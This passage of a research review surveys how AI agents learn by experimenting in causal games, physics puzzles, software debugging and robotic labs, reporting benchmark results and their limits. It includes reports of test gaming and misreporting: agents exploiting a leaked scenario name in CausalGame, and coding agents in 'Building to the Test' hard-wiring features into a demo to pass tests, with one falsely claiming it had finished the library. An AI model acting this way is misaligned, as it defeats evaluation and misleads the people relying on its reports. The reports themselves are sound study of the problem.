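More thinking time did not help GPT-5.5, which averaged 66.8% at its ordinary setting, 67.8% at "high" and 65.4% at "xhigh". These differences are smaller than the usual variation between runs. Longer reasoning can help an agent think of a better test, but it cannot recover the missing data from lost drones. Better data helped more, raising agents' average from 63.8% to 72.5% across the two main types of game when they received a balanced sample instead of one distorted by survival.

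Agents also had to explain their designs, and only 5–7% of runs got any credit for causal reasoning. Other language models gave the marks and agreed only moderately on the causal criteria. In one marked run printed in the paper, the judge gave zero because it had received no description of the true mechanism. The marks still have some predictive value. Among runs in which 75–85% of drones survived during exploration, those with full causal explanations did 3 points better in the final evaluation, while the rest did 4.5 points worse.

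In seven other games, a design can succeed without the agent understanding why. For example, drones fail because of electromagnetic interference, which is strongest in zones where they fly low. The set-up imitates old cholera data in which high ground seemed to protect people, although the disease actually came from contaminated water lower down. The agent may add one of five modules to the drone, and only the signal filter reduces interference. An agent that tested each module in a separate batch could discover that the filter works without learning about the interference.

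Some agents experimented on the game's software instead of on the drones. They found a scenario name that the software exposed by mistake, and in one run the agent inferred from it that conditions would change before the final evaluation. Access to the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 points in the affected runs. Chen and colleagues fixed the leak before collecting their main results.

### Knowing the physics but not the scene

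An agent may also fail when its evidence is sound and it already knows the general laws. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduces Interphyre, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles. The agent chooses the position and size of a red ball, and a simulator runs the scene. In the catapult level, the red ball has to land on one side of a catapult's arm to fling a green ball to a target. Every level has many layouts.

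Without experimenting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 68% of the puzzles in one easier level but none in the two hardest, "catapult" and "pass the parcel". GPT-6 Astra solved 6% in one of these two levels and none in the other. The models have learned the laws of motion, but the result depends on exactly when and where objects touch. A small change in the drop height can send the green ball in a completely different direction.

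Experimenting on each puzzle separately helped only a little. Sonnet had up to 25 turns per puzzle to inspect the scene, trace where the balls would go and run full simulations. With ReAct, a standard agent loop, it solved 11% of the catapult puzzles and 20% of the others. It kept no record of what it learned from one puzzle to the next.

### A library of lessons

HExA, the method that Chandra and colleagues propose, keeps such a record without changing any model's weights:

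1. A retriever selects the highest-rated entries in a library and adds them to the agent's prompt. The library can start empty or with lessons from earlier runs.
2. The agent works through a batch of practice puzzles and experiments on each.
3. A scoring rule rates each run from −1 to 1 for success and efficiency.
4. A language model called the evolver compares good runs with bad ones. It then adds, merges or deletes entries, within a size limit.
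5. The process repeats with a new batch. After the last batch the library stays fixed, and the agent uses it on new puzzles.

Some entries describe a strategy and when to use it, while others describe a common mistake, its cause and a correction. The evolver can also save a sound step from a failed run.

In one new catapult puzzle, the target was at position 3.50. The first drop recommended in the library was low, at height −0.5, and a trace showed the green ball landing too far away, at 4.78. The agent raised the drop to 0, expecting a shorter throw, but the ball landed behind the catapult at −0.92. According to the library, a change of 0.25 in height normally moves the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units, so a change of 0.5 should have moved it by 3 to 4, but the actual shift was 5.7.

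According to another entry, such a jump marks a region where small changes have large and irregular effects, and the agent should try the midpoint instead of adjusting in small steps. At height −0.25, the ball landed at 3.29. That was within the library's recommended margin of 0.8, so the agent ran the full simulation and solved the puzzle.

With the library, Sonnet solved 83% of new catapult puzzles and 96% of new "pass the parcel" puzzles. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% in one level and 76% in the other. Sonnet took 12.5 turns per catapult puzzle with the library, compared with 23.1 under ReAct.

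Sonnet solved 63% and 49% of the catapult puzzles with two other methods, which gave it records of past episodes. These methods added roughly three and four times as much text to the prompt as HExA did. Short lessons may work better partly because they leave out the failed attempts, which Cheng and colleagues found can lower performance.

Chandra and colleagues also tested the finished library without letting the agent experiment on the new puzzle. Together with the earlier results, this gives the comparison that the first section proposed for distinguishing substitutes from complements, although the knowledge here is in the prompt and not in the weights. The figures are Sonnet's averages over the two hardest levels:

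| | No experiments on the new puzzle | Experiments on the new puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 0% | about 16% |
| Library | 19%, or 45% with extended reasoning | 91% |

Experiments added about 16 points without the library and at least 46 with it, so the two were complements in these puzzles. The 25-turn limit may exaggerate this, because agents without the library used nearly all their turns on the catapult and might have solved more puzzles with more. An agent with the library hardly needed detailed results, since it still solved 90% when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded.

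Some of the library's lessons are facts about one level, such as where to drop the ball, while others are about how to experiment, such as when to stop making small adjustments. To see which lessons carry over, Chandra and colleagues had the evolver combine libraries from easier levels into one for the catapult level. The evolver had a description of the catapult level but no runs from it, and it removed coordinates and other details specific to the old levels. With this library, Sonnet solved 44% of the catapult puzzles, compared with 11% with no library and 83% with lessons from the catapult level itself.

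An agent can therefore get better at experimenting without any change to its weights, which the first section left in doubt. But it needs many practice puzzles in which failure has no consequences, and something to score its attempts.

The method also helped agents find laws. In DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark where agents work out the physics of simulated worlds, Claude Sonnet 5's explanations of one world scored 0.58 out of 1 without a library and 0.92 with one. Records of past episodes made almost no difference there.

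### Games without instructions

Interphyre states the agent's goal, whereas ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%. The score depends on both whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes.

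Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November, its *Results* (2026) listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Some other recent models remained far behind, including Grok 4.7 at 10% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 6%.

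The best models also need fewer actions than most people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

The original baseline was the second-best person's result, which is much harder to beat. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that this baseline gave luck too much weight, because one early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions.

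Astra's score depended heavily on how much it could remember. Under the standard set-up, it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. Another set-up also preserved its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
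| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

From low effort upwards, more reasoning helped when Astra had only its notes, perhaps because it wrote better ones, but made almost no difference when Astra could keep its earlier reasoning. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that GPT-6.2's perfect score also came from the set-up with more memory.

Astra took notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it made up for each game. When it could also run code, it wrote programs that simulated the game and searched for a plan. In a maze with moving guards, one of its programs checked its predictions against what happened. With a model this accurate, an agent can try out many plans in the program and take few actions in the game.

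These games are easier to experiment on than many real systems because the same action in the same state always has the same effect. They do not test whether an agent would notice that its data covered only the survivors. *CausalGame* does test this, but its results come from older models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra might do much better at designing drones, though it repaired only about half of the failing systems in ACED.

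## Finding and fixing bugs by running the program

The puzzles in the previous section came with a simulator in which failure had no consequences, and an agent can experiment almost as freely on ordinary software. It can copy a program, break the copy and start again from the original. The same input usually produces the same result, so the agent can answer in one run a question that took a hundred readings on the noisy website in the first section. It can also change a single line and leave the rest alone, or pause the program and read any variable.

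The source code also shows much of the causal structure. A line such as `load = 0.8 * workers` is a structural equation, and anyone who reads it can tell that `workers` determines `load` and not the reverse. But a reader may not know what values the variables take in a particular run, or which of several similar functions the program actually calls. Running the program reveals these local facts.

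An agent cannot learn what a program should do just by running it. It can observe that a function accepts an empty list, but it has to learn from the bug report, the documentation or the user whether that is a mistake. It can therefore fix the wrong thing even if it makes no errors in its experiments.

### From a hypothesis to a patch

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Part of Django takes an optional argument, `real_apps`, and should stop with an error if the value is of the wrong type, such as a list. An agent wrote a patch that checked the type, but only under the condition `if real_apps`. Python treats an empty list as false, so the program skipped the check and accepted the empty list.

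A test exposed the mistake, and the investigation breaks down into five steps:

- **Hypothesis:** the patch rejects every value of the wrong type.
- **Prediction:** if so, an empty list will cause an AssertionError, which Python raises when a check fails.
- **Experiment:** run a test that supplies an empty list and expects this error.
- **Observation:** no error occurs, so the test fails.
- **Conclusion:** the hypothesis is false, because the check misses empty lists.

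The agent then changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, which skips the check only when the caller supplies no value, and the same test passed. The test had caught the error in the first patch because it used an empty list. A test with a non-empty list would have passed on both patches.

A failed test can also show an agent that it is working in the wrong part of the code. In Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, a parameter of type `dict(str, str)` came out garbled because Sphinx split the text at the comma. The agent's first patch changed an unrelated parser. When the test still produced garbled text, the agent moved to the parser responsible. The source code had been available from the start, but the agent needed the test result to find the right part of it.

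### Scientific debugging

The computer scientist Andreas Zeller called these five steps "scientific debugging" and advised programmers to keep a written log of them. In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023) had a language model follow the procedure. Their system, AutoSD, gives the model a faulty function, a failing test and the error message. The model writes a hypothesis, a prediction and a short experiment, which either pauses the program to print a value or edits some code and reruns the test. Ordinary debugging software runs the experiment, and the model decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. After at most three rounds, the model writes a patch.

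AutoSD deletes rejected hypotheses from the prompt before the model writes the patch, because Kang and colleagues found that this improved the repairs. Cheng and colleagues later found that failed attempts in a model's input are similarly harmful.

The table compares AutoSD with the same model, a version of ChatGPT, when it wrote patches immediately:

| Bugs | Fixed without experiments | Fixed by AutoSD |
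|---|---|---|
| 200 short Python functions, each with one artificial error | 177 | 187 |
| Defects4J 1.2, a set of real Java bugs | 87 | 76 |
| Defects4J 2.0, further real Java bugs | 110 | 113 |

The experiments made little difference to the number of bugs fixed. Kang and colleagues were content with this because they mainly wanted AutoSD to produce explanations that programmers could check, which it did.

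A second comparison is more informative about the value of experiments. On the artificial bugs, the team had the model invent the debugger's output instead of seeing the real output. The share of runs that produced a patch passing all the tests fell from 73% to 63%. Real results also made the model's confidence a better indicator of whether its patch would pass. When the model declared debugging finished, its patch was 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass than when it did not. With invented results, such patches were 11 points less likely to pass.

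In the study by Geng and colleagues, the model that chose its own queries also wrote more reasoning, so the effects of the two were hard to separate. Here the model wrote hypotheses and conclusions in both versions, so the ten-point drop is better evidence that the observations themselves helped.

Many later agents do not keep Zeller's log. *Towards Structured, State-Aware, and Execution-Grounded Reasoning for Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that this is a mistake, because agents that do not record their assumptions tend to interpret each test result in isolation and may reintroduce problems they had already solved.

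### Looking inside a running program

Programmers often investigate a bug with a debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and lets them print variables or run extra code there. In *debug-gym*, Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models benefited from pdb, Python's standard debugger. Their hardest benchmark was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from public Python projects. For each issue, an agent has to change the project's code until it passes the tests for that issue. Unusually, the agents could read these tests, so they did not have to work out what the program should do.

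Every agent could view files, edit them and see the results of the tests. Some also had the debugger, either from the start or only after five edits:

| Model | Solved without the debugger | With the debugger from the start | With the debugger after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
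| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 4.8% |

On a set of short programming exercises, the debugger did not help, and GPT-4o's success rate fell from 76.4% to 69.7% when it had the debugger from the start. Yuan and colleagues found that the agents often issued commands without a clear strategy, and concluded that the agents were still far from using the debugger meaningfully.

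That verdict is harsh, given that the models' success rates rose by 11 to 20 points on real issues. Still, some of the gain may have had little to do with what the debugger revealed. Without the debugger, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite, although it was much better at the short exercises. Each agent was allowed only ten edits, and o1-preview may have used them up too quickly when it had fewer other actions to try.

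Claude 3.7 Sonnet did use the debugger well in one case, a small shopping-cart program with a test that expected a total of 10.225 to round to 10.23. It used the debugger to do the rounding and compare the result with 10.23, then replaced the rounding method and solved the problem. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B fixed the program's other bug, in how it applied discounts, but not the rounding.

The debugger's design may be part of the difficulty. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, point out that pdb shows a little information at a time, which suits a person at a keyboard, but an agent has to do a full run of the model for every command. They describe a bug in Astropy, a library for astronomers, in which a calculation gave a wrong matrix without any error message. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and pdb issued 29 commands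 without making clear progress on the bug.

Their alternative records a whole function call at once, including its inputs, the lines it executed, the values it changed and what it returned. In the Astropy case, such a record shows a function receiving correct data and returning a wrong matrix, because one line fills part of the matrix with ones instead of the actual values. When Xiang and colleagues added this tool to two existing agents, the agents solved 6.2% to 18.5% more issues.

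### Changing a value while the program is paused

A debugger also allows something closer to the interventions in the first section. Suppose a program crashes at line 40, and an agent suspects that the program should have cleaned a variable before line 10. The agent can pause the program at line 10, set the variable to a cleaned value and let the program continue. If the crash disappears, the agent has good evidence that the uncleaned value caused it. The source file has not changed, so the agent has nothing to undo if the guess was wrong.

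In *InspectCoder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system around this technique. One agent investigates the bug in the debugger and reports a cause, and another writes the patch. They tested it with Qwen2.5-Max on incorrect programs that the same model had written, 607 for general programming tasks and 151 for programming competitions. The strongest competing system, LDB, automatically records the values of variables throughout the program.

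| System | General tasks fixed | Competition tasks fixed |
|---|---|---|
| InspectCoder | 67.9% | 12.6% |
| LDB | 64.6% | 7.9% |
| InspectCoder without the strategy of changing values | 63.9% | 11.3% |
| InspectCoder without the strategy of inspecting values | 61.1% | 9.3% |
| InspectCoder without a debugger | 58.9% | 7.9% |
| InspectCoder without the software that manages the debugger | 25.7% | 4.1% |

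The lead over LDB is modest. On the competition tasks it amounts to 19 fixes against 12, which could be chance.

Removing the strategy of changing values lowered scores on the general tasks by 4 points, while removing the strategy of inspecting values lowered them by almost 7. In the graph-recovery tests, by contrast, observation alone was often not enough to determine the direction of an arrow. This difference probably arises because the source code already shows which variables affect which, and the agent mostly lacks the values.

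An agent that operated a debugger badly did much worse than one with no debugger. Wang and colleagues had written software that tracks the debugger's state and blocks commands that make no sense in that state. Without this software, the agent got caught in loops of errors and fixed only 25.7% of the general tasks.

### Do agents need to write tests?

Most coding agents run code without a debugger, often by writing small test files. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people had screened for quality. The agent can't see the official tests, so it has to decide for itself whether its patch works.

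Models that wrote more tests did not necessarily solve more issues. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and wrote new test files in 2.4% of its runs. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% and wrote them in 83.6%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them in 97.6%.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of tests, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing solved with unsolved issues has a similar problem, because the issues differ in difficulty. Agents that wrote tests ran them 4.8 times on average for issues they solved and 6.5 times for issues they did not. The extra runs are unlikely to have caused the failures, since harder issues probably lead to both more testing and more failure.

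Chen and colleagues therefore intervened on the prompt. They told two models to write new test files and two others not to, and compared the results with each model's earlier runs on the same 500 issues:

| Model | Instruction | Runs that changed as instructed | Solved before | Solved after | Change in text the model had to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write test files | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
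| Gemini 3 Pro | Write test files | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in solved issues is statistically significant, but the test files may still have helped. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so a real loss of several points is quite possible. The two models that had to stop writing test files lost 22 solutions between them.

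GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 issues that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per issue, so the model's ordinary randomness could account for much of this change.

The more important limit is that the instruction concerned only new test files. An agent without them could still run the project's existing tests or type a short command to see what a function returned. Agents used even the test files largely to observe what the program did. In its solved runs with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four times as many statements that printed a value as statements that checked one. GPT-5.2 may have done similar experiments without saving them in a file. The study therefore covers only one way of experimenting, and it provides little evidence about how agents would do if they could not run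 code at all.

### Taking execution away

*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) limited how often agents could execute code and, in one condition, prohibited it. It reports that restricted agents solved about as many issues as unrestricted ones, at much lower cost. Execution helped confirm correct hypotheses, but it also sent agents into unproductive searches or led them away from a correct solution.

A later test with a stronger model found a clearer benefit. *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives* (2026) describes HERMES, a system that coordinates the work of a coding agent. The researchers removed its feedback from execution and left the rest unchanged. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores were:

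| Benchmark | With execution feedback | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| SWE Refactor, on restructuring code | 31.0 | 21.5 |
| Terminal-Bench, on command-line work | 51.8 | 43.6 |
| DevOps-Gym, on building and operating software | 55.4 | 48.2 |

On SWE-bench, the score fell by 3.2 points, which roughly doubled the share of issues left unsolved, from 3.0% to 6.2%. On the other benchmarks, the score fell by 7 to 10 points. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line work, so the agent presumably still saw some results there, and a complete ban might have lowered its score more.

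The two findings are compatible if the value of running code depends on how much an agent can learn by reading. SWE-bench uses well-known public projects, and a model has probably read much of their code in training, so trained knowledge can take the place of experiments. Command-line work depends more on the state of a particular machine, which reading source code does not reveal.

### One misunderstanding in both the patch and the test

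*To Run or Not to Run* also points out that a test can mislead, and Tao and colleagues explain one way this happens. Suppose a bug occurs only when a function receives an empty list, and the agent misses this condition in the bug report. It repairs the function for ordinary lists and then writes a test with an ordinary list. The test passes and the agent stops, but the bug is still there.

The agent bases both the patch and the test on its reading of the bug report. That reading is a confounder, so when the patch passes the test, this is only weak evidence that either is correct. More tests from the same agent may not help, because the same oversight can affect all of them.

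A second agent could write the test without seeing the patch. Suppose, with invented figures, that the repairer and the tester each read a report correctly 70% of the time, independently of each other. Suppose also that a patch passes only when both have read the report in the same way, and that one third of their joint misreadings agree:

| Repairer's reading | Tester's reading | Share of cases | Test result |
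|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 49% | Pass |
| Correct | Wrong | 21% | Fail |
| Wrong | Correct | 21% | Fail |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 3% | Pass |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 6% | Fail |

If one agent wrote both the patch and the test, the patch would always pass and would be correct 70% of the time. With a separate tester, a patch that passes is correct in 49 of 52 cases (94%). But a patch that fails is correct in 21 of 48 cases (44%), and an agent that trusts the test may then break a correct patch by changing it. If the tester reads only 40% of reports correctly, 64% of the patches that fail are correct.

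### Who writes the test

Tao and colleagues' system, ExecCritic, uses separate agents to write the test and the patch. The test agent sees the bug report and the faulty code and writes a test. A program checks that the test fails on the faulty code, then freezes the test so the repair agent cannot change it. The repair agent writes a patch, sees the test's output but not its source code, and can revise the patch up to five times. If the patch passes, the system submits it immediately.

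A test may fail on the faulty code because the test itself is wrong. Tao and colleagues therefore count a test as valid only if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the project's reference repair. They use the reference repair to measure and train the test agent, but don't show it to either agent.

Both agents used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. The table shows how many SWE-bench Verified issues the repair agent solved with tests from different sources, before and after Tao and colleagues trained it:

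| Who wrote the tests | Issues with a valid test | Solved, untrained repair agent | Solved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The projects' own developers (the benchmark's official tests) | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained Qwen model made the repair agent worse, while tests from GPT-5.6 made it better. The agent had the same weights and number of revisions in both cases, so the difference came from the tests. This is stronger evidence about the choice of experiment than Chen and colleagues could obtain by changing how many test files an agent wrote.

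The 22.2% figure slightly exaggerates how bad the untrained model's tests were. It covers all 500 issues, including those for which the model never produced a test that failed on the faulty code. In those cases the system kept the first patch, so a bad test could not harm it. In the "nobody" case, the repair agent could still run its own checks before submitting its first patch.

Separate agents that share weights are also not fully independent. Two copies of Qwen may well miss the same condition in a report, even though neither sees the other's work.

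GPT-5.6 gained from separately written tests too, but much less on a harder benchmark:

| Benchmark | No separate test | Tests written by GPT-5.6 | Tests from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |

GPT-5.6's tests produced about half as much improvement as the benchmark's own tests on Verified, and about 6% as much on Pro. Tao and colleagues suggest that one test covers too little of what a Pro issue requires. The average Pro issue has 14.4 official tests that a repair must newly pass, compared with 3.0 for Verified, and the test agent concentrates on one behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

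The benchmark's tests are a generous comparison, because they also help decide whether the final patch counts as correct, and an agent working on a new bug has no such tests. With them, GPT-5.6 could repair many more Pro issues when a test showed what was still wrong. Its main difficulty on those issues was working out what to test.

### Training the tester

Tao and colleagues first trained the test agent to imitate 5,000 records of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing tests. This raised the agent's share of valid tests from 22.2% to 39.6%, and doubling the number of records did not raise it further. They then used reinforcement learning, which raised the share to 62.2%. The agent received a reward for a valid test, and a larger one if the test also accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones from a pool of candidates.

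The content of the records seems to have mattered. Another version of the agent, which imitated GPT-5.6 without seeing its reasoning, reached 35.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised this only to 36.2%. This version also had a different teacher model, so the missing reasoning may not be the whole cause. However, Lampinen and colleagues also found that networks learned to experiment better when the records included explanations.

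With both agents trained, the system solved 72.6% of the Verified issues, 11.4 points more than the untrained repair agent alone. Of that gain, 7.1 points came from better first patches and 4.3 from the tests and revisions. Some of the gain may also reflect the extra computation used to write and run tests.

The training issues came from a different collection, so the test agent mainly gained skill at writing tests, not knowledge of these particular bugs. The untrained agent could run as many experiments as the trained one, but running them did not make up for its lack of skill in designing them. The trained agent's skill also varied by language. After training on Python alone, it wrote valid tests for 66.7% of issues in Rust and 58.3% in C++, but for only 26.1% in C and 2.4% in Java.

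### When the tests are right and the work is still wrong

Even correct tests give information only about the behaviour they check. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, a package of code that programmers can use in their own applications. The study used 222 correct tests of the table's behaviour. They ran on a small demonstration program, because an application has to display the table before anyone can test it.

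In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They built real libraries, but these passed only 148 to 189 tests. The agents had checked their work with their own tests, which did not cover how the table responds to a user. One agent considered testing the table in a browser but decided that its simpler tests were enough.

In another twelve runs, the agents could run the 222 tests and see which ones failed, but not how the tests worked. In eleven of these runs, the agent used the tests and passed 221 or 222 of them. In seven of those eleven, however, the agent had written at least one of the table's main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demonstration program, and the library's version was missing or unused. One agent reported that it had finished the components, although it had delivered no library.

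The tests were accurate, but they didn't check which code produced the behaviour. To find out, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns and ran the tests again, a simple intervention that the agents could have made themselves. In a run where the library handled the resizing, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed. In one of the GPT-5.5 runs, all 29 still passed.

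## Laboratory agents that run physical experiments

A laboratory agent uses up its samples, may wait a day for a result, and rarely gets exactly the same reading twice, whereas a coding agent can restore a broken program from a copy and rerun a test in seconds. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate requires almost no resources, with biomedical research, where tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative.

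A laboratory agent's good result may come from the model's prior knowledge, from the experiments, or from other software and people. The claim that experimentation can substitute for trained causal knowledge depends on how much the experiments contributed.

### What a physical test costs

Small effects take many readings to detect when measurements are noisy. Suppose two mixtures differ by 10% in how much protein they yield, and repeated readings of the same mixture vary by 17%. An agent needs about 23 readings of each mixture before the difference is twice its standard error. If the readings vary by 40%, it needs 128 of each.

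Noise can also change which test is best. In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose several mechanisms, then ran the experiment on which their predictions differed most. In simulated laboratories without noise, this was two to five times as efficient as the strongest competing methods. In a real laboratory, the experiment with the largest predicted difference may not be the best choice. If two hypotheses differ by 10 units at a setting where readings have a standard deviation of 20, it takes 16 readings to make the difference twice the standard error. If they differ by only 5 units at a setting where the standard deviation is 2, one reading is enough.

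Slow reactions force an agent to work in batches. In the protein experiments described below, a reaction usually took 20 hours, so running 28,000 reactions one after another would have taken 64 years. Robots ran hundreds at once, but the agent could not use the result of one test to choose another in the same batch. It had to include repeats, controls and tests of several hypotheses in each batch.

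Materials also cost money, and some are irreplaceable. An agent should therefore maximize information gain per dollar or per day, not per test, and run cheap tests before it uses up a scarce sample.

Machines also break down. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix, bake and scan powders overnight. A jammed rack or a spilled sample can halt the work until a graduate student logs in remotely and tries to fix it.

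### Protein mixtures designed by GPT-5

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells, by mixing DNA that encodes the protein with lysate (the contents of broken-open cells), salts, sugars and other reagents. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 had to find mixtures that made a fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus controls.

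| Round | Mixtures tested | New in this round | Result compared with the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no examples or results | – |
| 1 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 2 | 3,586 | Further results, and extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 3 | 3,211 | Further results, web access, a computer, scientific papers, more detailed data, new DNA and better lysate | A jump in both |
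| 4 | 4,244 | Further results | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 5 | 7,809 | Further results, and a new way of selecting designs | Similar cost, much higher yield |

The costs in the table cover only the mixture. The best cost per gram of protein fell in every round. The reaction counts add up to 28,008, although Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates, whereas the six rounds in the table used 480 plates.

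The best mixture made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which another team had set in 2025.

Prior knowledge clearly contributed. GPT-5 designed round 0 entirely from what it had learned in training. It also suggested ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA before it had seen the 2025 recipe, which relied on both.

Round 1 is the clearest evidence that feedback helped, because the main change was that GPT-5 now had results. Round 4 is similar. A fair test would still need a comparison group of mixtures that GPT-5 designed without the results or with false ones. The jump in round 3 is weak evidence about feedback, because GPT-5 gained tools, papers and the record recipe at the same time as people improved the DNA and lysate.

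The 40% reduction in price per gram also reflects decisions that GPT-5 did not make. The best mixture cost about $1,280 per litre, compared with $1,676 for the 2025 recipe, and yielded 27% more protein. If the reported reagent cost of $26 per gram applies to this mixture, about $330 of the $390 saved per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, which the standard protocol fixed for every reaction. At the old recipe's yield, this saving alone would have lowered the price to about $560 per gram, achieving half of the total reduction. Less lysate and DNA would normally produce less protein, so GPT-5's reagents probably contributed more than this calculation suggests.

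The $422 price also comes from follow-up tests in tubes, which get more oxygen than the robots' small wells. In the wells, the same mixture yielded 0.29 grams per litre, barely more than the estimated 0.25 for the 2025 recipe. Another of GPT-5's mixtures yielded 0.72 grams per litre in the wells and cost $430 per gram in tubes.

GPT-5's conclusions about single ingredients are less secure than its results for whole mixtures. In round 5, mixtures with the additive spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures would contain spermidine and may have added it mostly to recipes that were already good, in which case the rest of the recipe would be a confounder. To isolate the effect, GPT-5 would have to test the same recipes with and without spermidine. Smith and colleagues describe GPT-5's explanations as plausible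 but in need of further experiments.

People prepared and loaded the materials, wrote the robots' protocols and bought the reagents that GPT-5 suggested. They also fixed a problem that GPT-5 had identified in round 0, when copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%. Staff diluted some solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately and changed others that were forming solids, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes models as lacking this kind of practical skill, although they contain much of the knowledge in papers and textbooks.

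Other software checked that the robots could carry out each design. Only two of the 480 plates had a basic design flaw. In one, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well.

### A yeast laboratory that also uses logic

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower et al., 2026) describes a system for studying brewer's yeast, built at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the team gave the system previous studies and knowledge of the yeast's genome and metabolism. The system then proposed questions, recommended experiments and used the results to refine its hypotheses.

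Much of the prior knowledge therefore came from data that people supplied, not only from the language model's weights. The system also includes symbolic relational learning, which finds logical rules in structured data. For example, it might find that yeast accumulates a substance if it lacks the gene for the enzyme that breaks the substance down. According to *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, these logical methods, fixed vocabularies and experimental constraints made the automated work more coherent and reliable.

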